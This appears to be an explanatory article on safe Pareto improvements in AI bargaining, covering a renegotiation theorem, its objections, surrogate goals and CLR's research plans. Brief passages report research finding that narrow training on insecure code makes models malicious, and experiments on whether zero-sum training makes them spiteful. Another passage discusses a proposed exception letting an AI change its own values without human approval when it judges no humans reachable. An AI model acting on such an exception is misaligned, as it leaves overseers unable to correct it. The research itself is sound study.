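| Ben accepts outcomes that give Ann | Result with Ann's original set | Result if Ann adds (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| at most 1 | (1, ½) | (1, 1) |
| at most 1½ | (1½, ½) | (1½, ½) or (1, 1), depending on the selection function |

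In the first case, adding (1, 1) helps Ben without lowering Ann's payoff. In the second, it may lower her payoff by ½. If her set has to be the same in both cases, she may prefer to leave (1, 1) out, and Ben could get only ½. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore make the sets conditional, so that what Ann's program accepts can depend on what Ben's program would accept. She can then add (1, 1) only when doing so won't lower her payoff.

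### Which outcomes to add

The Pareto meet minimum (PMM) defines the guarantee. It gives each player the lowest payoff they get in any Pareto-efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are Slot 1, Slot 2 and lotteries between the two. Slot 3 is not efficient, because Slot 1 is better for Ann and just as good for Ben. Among the efficient outcomes, Ann's lowest payoff is 1, in Slot 2, and Ben's is 1, in Slot 1. The PMM is therefore (1, 1), which happens to match the payoffs in Slot 3.

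A rule called the Pareto meet projection determines what each player should add to their set. Ann starts from the outcome that the programs would otherwise reach. If Ben gets less than 1 there, she raises him to 1, and otherwise she leaves his payoff as it is. She then adds every available outcome that gives Ben exactly this payoff, and gives her at least 1 and at least what she had. In symbols, for an old outcome *a* and a new outcome *b*:

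*u*(Ann, *b*) ≥ max{1, *u*(Ann, *a*)} and *u*(Ben, *b*) = max{1, *u*(Ben, *a*)}

Ben does the same with the roles reversed. If the programs would otherwise mismatch, Ann adds all the outcomes from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and Ben adds all those from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The only outcome on both lists is (1, 1). If the programs would otherwise reach (1½, ½), Ann's list runs from (1½, 1) to (3, 1) and Ben's from (1½, 1) to (1½, 2½). Both lists include (1½, 1), so Ben gains ½ and Ann loses nothing.

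Ann has a reason not to be more generous. If she also accepted the even lottery worth (2, 2), Ben could stop accepting Slot 1 and hold out for the lottery, and she would get 2 where she might have had 3. As long as she offers only her projection, Ben has no such outcome to hold out for.

### The theorem and its proof

The main result, Theorem 3, states that for any subjective equilibrium in which some player gets less than their PMM payoff, there is another subjective equilibrium, with the same beliefs, in which all players have added their projections and get at least their PMM payoffs. The result holds for any number of players, and they do not need to agree on an SPI in advance. They must know each other's payoffs, commit independently and at the same time, and be able to trust that each program will do what its code specifies.

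The theorem has three further conditions. One is that lotteries or something similar must make in-between payoffs available, so that the projections are never empty. Another is that the selection function must be transitive, which means that if the agreement set gains outcomes that everyone likes at least as much as the original pick, the new pick must be at least as good for everyone as the original. Without transitivity, Ben's addition to his set might lead the function to select an outcome that Ann likes better and he likes less.

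The remaining condition is the non-punishment assumption. If a player uses a program that never renegotiates, or thinks another player might, that program must respond to a renegotiation program exactly as it would to the renegotiation program's default. Each player must also be certain that adding a projection won't make the others bargain harder. If Ann adds hers, Ben's program may keep its set unchanged or add outcomes from her projection, but it may not remove any outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues find this plausible because Ann has added no outcome that is both better for Ben and worse for her than the one they would otherwise have reached. The theorem depends heavily on this assumption, which is open to dispute.

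DiGiovanni and colleagues begin the proof by treating every program as a renegotiation program, since one that never renegotiates behaves like one with an empty renegotiation set. For each program Ann thinks Ben might use, they then compare the results of her original program and the version that includes her projection. If Ben's program accepts nothing in her projection, the outcome stays the same. If it accepts something, the agreement set gains outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the original result. The programs now settle on one of these outcomes if they had no deal before, and if they already had a deal, transitivity ensures that the new one is no worse for either player.

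Adding her projection therefore never lowers Ann's payoff, whichever of these programs Ben has submitted, so her expected payoff cannot fall. The same argument applies to Ben. If both add their projections, neither gets less than 1. For any outcome that would give one of them less, their projections always share a point that raises any payoff below 1 to 1 and leaves higher payoffs unchanged. Both programs accept this point, so they do not stop at the worse outcome.

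The proof shows that adding the projection never hurts a player, but it may not help either. If Ann is certain that Ben will give in, she expects to get 3 with or without it. The guarantee therefore also requires players to add their projections when they are indifferent. DiGiovanni and colleagues think they would, because a larger set leaves more room for agreement. This seems reasonable for players who have even slight doubts about their own beliefs, but it is an assumption about their preferences and doesn't follow from maximizing expected payoff.

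The PMM predates this result. In the 1990s the economist Matthew Rabin studied players who talk before a game, and showed that they get at least their PMM payoffs in bargaining problems if they know each other's strategies. The guarantee failed when their beliefs about each other could be wrong. Vasco Santos found similar results in 2000 for players who take turns making announcements. DiGiovanni and colleagues replace talk with commitments that the other side can read, which recovers the guarantee for players with mistaken beliefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky had also described a procedure in 2013 that secures the PMM when everyone uses it, but he did not prove that each player would choose to use it.

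### Why the guarantee stops at the PMM

At (1, 1), Ann can still hope to move to Slot 1, and Ben to Slot 2, without either taking anything from the other. Any outcome that gives Ben more than 1 rules out Ann's 3, so she has no reason to accept one if she is almost sure that Ben will accept Slot 1 in the end. If Ben is just as sure that Ann will accept Slot 2, they get 1 each.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that more rounds of renegotiation need not solve this, even if the players have to make some progress in every round. Suppose there are ten rounds, and each player expects the other to concede almost everything by the last one. Each then offers as little as possible along the way. If each concedes 0.001 per round, they finish at (1.01, 1.01). For any number of rounds and any margin above the PMM, however small, some beliefs that satisfy the theorem's assumptions leave the players within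 that margin.

In the Scheduling Game, the theorem implies that Ann and Ben avoid the outcome (0, 0), but they may still fail to reach an efficient one. At (1, 1) their payoffs total 2, half of the 4 they would get at Slot 1 or Slot 2.

### A war over territory

The July 2024 post applies the result to a game called Costly War. Aliceland and Bobbesia can divide a territory worth 100 any way they like, but if they don't agree, they fight a war that gives each a payoff of −50. The efficient outcomes are the possible divisions of the territory. Each country gets 0 in its worst division, so the PMM is (0, 0), compared with (−50, −50) for war.

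Suppose each country commits to a bargaining strategy and also proposes a fallback to replace war. The fallback takes effect only if both propose the same one. Aliceland demands the whole territory and proposes (0, 0). If Bobbesia gives in, Aliceland gets 100, as it would have without the fallback. If Bobbesia refuses, Aliceland gets 0 instead of −50. As long as neither country bargains differently because of the fallback, it makes failure less harmful and no more likely. But Aliceland may refuse any fallback that gives Bobbesia more than 0 if it is confident that Bobbesia will propose one that gives Aliceland everything. The countries can then avoid war but still lose the whole 100 they could have divided.

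The post concludes that two nuclear powers will avoid total annihilation if both would rather yield to any demand than face it. This holds only for annihilation that is certain, because the guarantee concerns average payoffs, and a lottery can have an acceptable average while still risking disaster. In Costly War, a coin toss between war and an even split would give each country an average of 0, the same as leaving the territory empty. In the earlier game of Chicken, the PMM is −1 for each driver, and only a lottery with a 10% chance of a crash gives both drivers exactly −1 on average. That is far better than a certain crash, but to remove the danger entirely, the players would need a harmless outcome with payoffs at least as high, such as Slot 3 in the Scheduling Game, and programs that choose it over the lottery.

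## Whether AI systems would accept such agreements

The 2024–2025 result guarantees Ann and Ben their fallback only if each expects the other not to bargain harder because of it. The argument for expecting this was that Ben gains nothing by bargaining harder, since Ann adds no outcome that is both better for him and worse for her. The researcher Lukas Finnveden found a flaw in this argument. As DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), the published program offers the fallback to anyone who uses a renegotiation program of the same general kind, so the other side has little to lose by bargaining harder against it.

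The Scheduling Game can illustrate the problem, though the example is not Finnveden's. Suppose Ann insists on Slot 1, which is worth 3 to her and 1 to Ben. If he refuses, they miss each other and he gets 0, so refusing costs him 1. If both accept Slot 3 as a fallback, he gets 1 even when he refuses, so refusing costs him nothing. It may also pay off, because he doesn't know which program Ann will submit. Let *q* be the chance that hers would give in and name Slot 2, worth 3 to Ben, if he insisted on it:

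| | Ben gives in | Ben insists | He should insist if |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 1 | 3*q* | *q* is above 1/3 |
| Unconditional fallback | 1 | 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* | *q* is above 0 |

With the fallback, Ben will insist if he thinks there is any chance that Ann will give in. This could hurt her. She insisted on Slot 1 in the first place because she thought Ben was likely enough to give in that insisting was worth more than 1 to her. If the fallback means he never gives in, she gets exactly 1 and would have done better not to offer it.

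The theorem still holds, because it covers only the case where players expect no punishment. But the objection removes the main reason to think they would expect none.

### A conditional offer

One of the paper's authors outlined a repair in the comments on Macé's 2024 post. Ann's program would accept the fallback only if Ben's program does not punish her for offering it. If Ben holds out because of the fallback, he loses it and gets 0. He again loses 1 by refusing, and he should insist only if *q* is above 1/3, as before.

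The comment called the repair promising but expressed little confidence that it works. In April 2026, DiGiovanni thought the repair looked straightforward but still needed formal confirmation. The published algorithm still made the offer unconditionally at that time. The last listed version of *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* dates from February 2025. The conference abstract by DiGiovanni and colleagues calls the conditions on players' beliefs "mild". The post *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* originally did too, but since a revision in July 2026 it has called them arguably strong.

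Even if the repair works, it only deters players who want the fallback. A second objection, which DiGiovanni credits to Finnveden and James Faville, concerns players who refuse to renegotiate at all. Such players may avoid looking closely at the other side's program, for fear that responding to its details would make them exploitable. They might instead use a crude test, such as whether the other side uses SPIs, and demand more if it does. Withdrawing the fallback wouldn't deter them, so Ann would need some other reason to believe that her willingness to renegotiate won't count against her.

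### What the programs have to reveal

The repair also requires a lot of transparency. Ann's program has to establish how Ben's program would have responded if she had not offered the fallback, a situation that never occurs. In a program game, Ann's program can work this out from Ben's code. According to DiGiovanni, one of the assumptions CLR wants to relax is that real AI systems can precisely verify such counterfactual behaviour.

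Some arrangements may need only commitments that others can verify after the fact. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied SPIs based on such commitments in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. In their set-up, the players choose a substitute game and a rule that assigns a real outcome to each of its results. Their representatives play the substitute game, and the players then carry out the outcome the rule assigns. Simulated conflict has much the same structure, since a simulated war decides who gets the real territory. In March 2026, Sauerberg presented related work at a seminar that the Cooperative AI Foundation announced as *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026). The announcement covers agreements that improve a game's payoffs without changing its strategic structure, but it doesn't mention Macé's work or renegotiation programs.

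The players must also know each other's payoffs, since Ann cannot work out which outcomes to add without knowing Ben's. Macé and colleagues considered this the easier condition to relax. In their post, they suggested that players could commit to disclosing private information only if the other side meets certain terms, and they expected this extension to be straightforward.

Timing could matter more, because the theorem assumes that the players commit independently, and an AI system that broadcasts its commitment first may be able to influence what the others choose. The 2024 post mentions unpublished work on players who move in turn, which needed stronger assumptions about beliefs. In that work, each player uses the default program it would have used if the others had been unwilling to renegotiate, and renegotiates only with players who do the same. DiGiovanni wrote in 2026 that the core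 argument did not seem to need simultaneous choice, but that this still had to be checked precisely. If agreement is harder when one side moves first, an AI developer could lose the chance of an SPI by waiting too long.

### Why decision theory matters

The theorem also requires each player either to regard its own commitment as negligible evidence about what the others will commit to, or to ignore such evidence. Two AI systems with similar training might do neither, because each could reasonably think that the other tends to reach the same conclusions.

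The proof shows that adding the fallback never hurts Ann against any program that Ben might have submitted. This settles the matter only if the probabilities of Ben's programs stay the same whichever option she chooses. Suppose instead that Ann expects Ben to reason as she does. If she offers a fallback, he has probably offered one too, and feels safer insisting on his own slot. She might put the chance that he gives in at 60% if she offers no fallback and 20% if she does:

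- Without the fallback, she expects 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
- With it, she expects 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4.

Adding the fallback still doesn't hurt her against any particular program, but it is evidence that she faces a less favourable one. Under evidential decision theory, which counts what a choice indicates as well as what it causes, she should therefore leave the fallback out. Under causal decision theory, she should add it, because her choice has no effect on the program Ben has already submitted. With other numbers, the evidence could favour the fallback, for example if offering one suggested that Ben was more willing to compromise. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict what two similar AI systems would do unless we also know how they reason about their similarity.

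The 2024 post lists this among its open problems, along with the possibility that AI systems don't maximize expected utility at all.

### Surrogate goals and inflated demands

Surrogate goals are another way to achieve an SPI. From the start, the target of a threat gives the threatener something harmless to threaten, rather than looking for a better outcome after bargaining fails. The target can do this alone, whereas a renegotiation program changes nothing unless the other side has one too.

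DiGiovanni describes a weaker version in which the target changes only its policy for responding to threats, not what it cares about. The target treats a harmless threat exactly as it would treat a real threat that is slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. If the threatener doubts that the target will do this, the target can widen the gap to compensate the threatener for the risk. For instance, it could respond to a harmless threat that would leave the threatener worse off by 1.6 as it would to a real one that would leave the threatener worse off by 2.

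Surrogate goals might also be easier to verify, because an AI's rivals could check that its developers had given it the new goal without working out how it would have behaved in every other situation. Renegotiation, however, affects only the negotiation, while a new goal could have side effects elsewhere. Macé and colleagues mention surrogate goals as one way real AI systems might come to satisfy the conditions of their theorem, but their proof is about renegotiation.

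Either method can encourage recklessness. A party that expects a soft landing may start by demanding more, just as an insured driver may take less care. An SPI leaves everyone at least as well off as under the strategies it modifies, but those strategies may be more aggressive because the parties expected it. Other parties may therefore agree to an SPI only if it doesn't inflate demands. DiGiovanni considers two ways to make this precise:

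- **Participation independence:** an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other side had not taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** an agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the other side would not take part.

An agent might demand 60% of a resource whether or not its rival takes part, but only because it expected the rival to take part. If it had known that the rival would not, it would have demanded 50%. Such an agent satisfies participation independence but not foreknowledge independence.

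The 2024–2025 result guarantees participation independence because the players choose at the same time and a renegotiation program keeps its default demands. It doesn't guarantee foreknowledge independence, since Ann could pick a tougher default program because she expects Ben to accept a fallback, and the theorem would still compare her payoff only with what that tougher program would have got her. DiGiovanni leaves open whether foreknowledge independence is necessary, though some researchers consider it important.

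If it is, surrogate goals probably have to come before other bargaining commitments. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who plans to hand their resources to an AI in twenty years. It would be a problem if knowing that the AI would have a surrogate goal changed many of their decisions in the meantime. By the handover, they would have chosen their demands without fearing the threats those demands might provoke.

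Oesterheld has also pointed out that the original case for SPIs shows only that they improve on the default, which may not be the relevant alternative. The parliaments of Aliceland and Bobbesia both do better by sending unarmed leaders than by letting their commissions raise armies, but one parliament might do better still with a third instruction, such as never to back down. DiGiovanni presents the 2024–2025 result as an attempt to close this gap. A renegotiation wrapper can be added to any program, including one that never backs down, so the argument doesn't depend on a particular default.

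### CLR after 2024

CLR changed its leadership and much of its research while these questions were open. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor research director. In February, Taylor and Cook (2025) announced in *2025 Plans* that most of CLR's research effort would go into empirical work that outsiders could readily assess. They hoped to make CLR known as a leader in one area relevant to s-risks and to work more closely with AI companies and government institutes. Taylor left in August, and Niels Warncke now leads the empirical research.

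CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) divides the group's main research into two parts, one of which is empirical and studies the personas, or characters, that language models can take on. CLR researchers helped discover that training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. They also began unpublished experiments on whether training AI systems on zero-sum games makes them spiteful. Macé's 2023 post was about the same danger, but the review doesn't name him.

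The conceptual work aims to get AI systems to use SPIs, and CLR had begun drafting policies to propose to AI companies. According to the review, the work on why AI systems might not use SPIs by default goes back to an untitled 2024 CLR post, which Macé may have written.

### The 2026 agenda

CLR held a workshop on these proposals in February 2026, and DiGiovanni published the new agenda in April. DiGiovanni expects that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs without help. The worry is that earlier systems, or the people in charge of them, could mistakenly rule SPIs out first. The agenda's value therefore depends on how likely such mistakes are and whether a small group outside the AI companies can prevent them, both of which are hard to estimate.

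A system might lock in a crude demand that leaves no room for an SPI, or behave in a way that gives its rivals no reason to agree to one. Its developers might also prevent an SPI through a safety rule that looks sensible, such as forbidding the AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans. The exception would have little downside if AI systems applied it honestly and competently, but it lets them decide whether anyone is available to overrule them, which developers may be reluctant to allow.

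In the first part of the agenda, CLR plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out SPIs, including when a user asks for them, and whether they overlook an SPI that would clearly help. Other tests would look for plain errors in reasoning about SPIs, or overconfidence about questions that experts still dispute. The tests would start with ordinary chats, then move to negotiations between models that delegate to other agents, and then to more elaborate simulated environments. DiGiovanni concedes that clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and that tests of today's models may reveal little about later ones. Correcting the failures could also have bad side effects, so the tests focus on narrow mistakes rather than general bargaining style.

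The second part covers the theoretical questions about punishment, timing and verification, and is meant to produce a case that AI companies can act on cheaply. The third is preparation for handing some of the theoretical work to AI research assistants. In April 2026 DiGiovanni found that models were mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of background material, but were useful for some tasks. CLR is building a benchmark to track which tasks it can trust them with. One planned task is to find and fix errors in theoretical claims about SPIs, and Finnveden's objection shows why that would be useful.

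Macé's work matters most in the second part. DiGiovanni starts from the 2024–2025 result to ask when agents would individually prefer an SPI, and sets out to relax that result's assumptions. An appendix also cites Macé's post for showing how a special class of renegotiation programs can partly solve the selection problem. The agenda does not discuss open-minded updatelessness.

CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) says that by the middle of the year CLR had posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models would make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. It also says that very limited capacity had held back progress, and that CLR had scheduled a four-week course for August to train and recruit more people. CLR's list of research includes a guide to running further tests, and CLR has since published a post on why an agent might refuse an SPI. The reasons it gives are the temptation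 to demand more, the risk of signalling aggressiveness, and disagreement over which SPI to use. Its running example is renegotiation, which is close to the programs that Macé and colleagues analysed. The list also includes DiGiovanni's plans for 2027, which may change after feedback from experts.

### Bargaining without the theorem's assumptions

In June 2026 DiGiovanni published *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, which drops several of the theorem's assumptions. It divides an interaction into two phases. In the first, each AI decides which commitments to make, when to make them, and how much to learn about the other's commitments beforehand. An AI can commit in stages, for example by first binding itself to a decision theory and choosing its demands later, and it can develop new abilities along the way, such as tools that make its commitments easier to verify. In the second phase, each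 AI credibly reports its demands and what it will do if they cannot agree.

An AI may even choose not to listen to its rival. Suppose it wants to use a sophisticated bargaining program but cannot yet commit to it credibly. The rival could use the delay to lock in a high demand, but this is worthwhile only if the first AI will hear about the demand and respond. The first AI can remove the incentive by making sure it doesn't hear. But the rival can do the same, and then both may commit blindly to incompatible demands, so the commitment race can recur among agents that can make conditional commitments.

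DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents maximize expected utility, commit simultaneously, have fixed abilities, make all their commitments at once, or can verify each other's code in detail. In a footnote, DiGiovanni writes that an earlier paper made all five assumptions but still calls it an important result. The description fits the 2025 paper with Clifton and Macé. The new model still leaves out private information and partly credible commitments. It is also purely qualitative, so it covers more realistic situations than the theorem but doesn't guarantee any agent a minimum payoff.

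### Putting the two strands together

CLR's plans for 2026 briefly connect Macé's two lines of work. Alongside its proposals on SPIs, CLR considered encouraging AI systems to think about open-minded decision theory. The plans give no details and do not cite *Open-minded updatelessness*, but the two lines of work could plausibly help each other. An AI that locked in its demands before learning about SPIs might refuse to reconsider its commitments. An open-minded AI would consider what it should have committed to if it had known about SPIs, and could add a fallback to its existing demands. It would also have set those demands without counting on an SPI, which is roughly what foreknowledge independence requires.

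The combination could also cause problems. A rival could try to exploit an AI's willingness to reconsider by pointing it to an SPI that favours the rival. An AI that keeps revising its principles of choice might also start treating its own commitments as evidence about those of similar systems. The proof that it should accept a fallback would then no longer apply.
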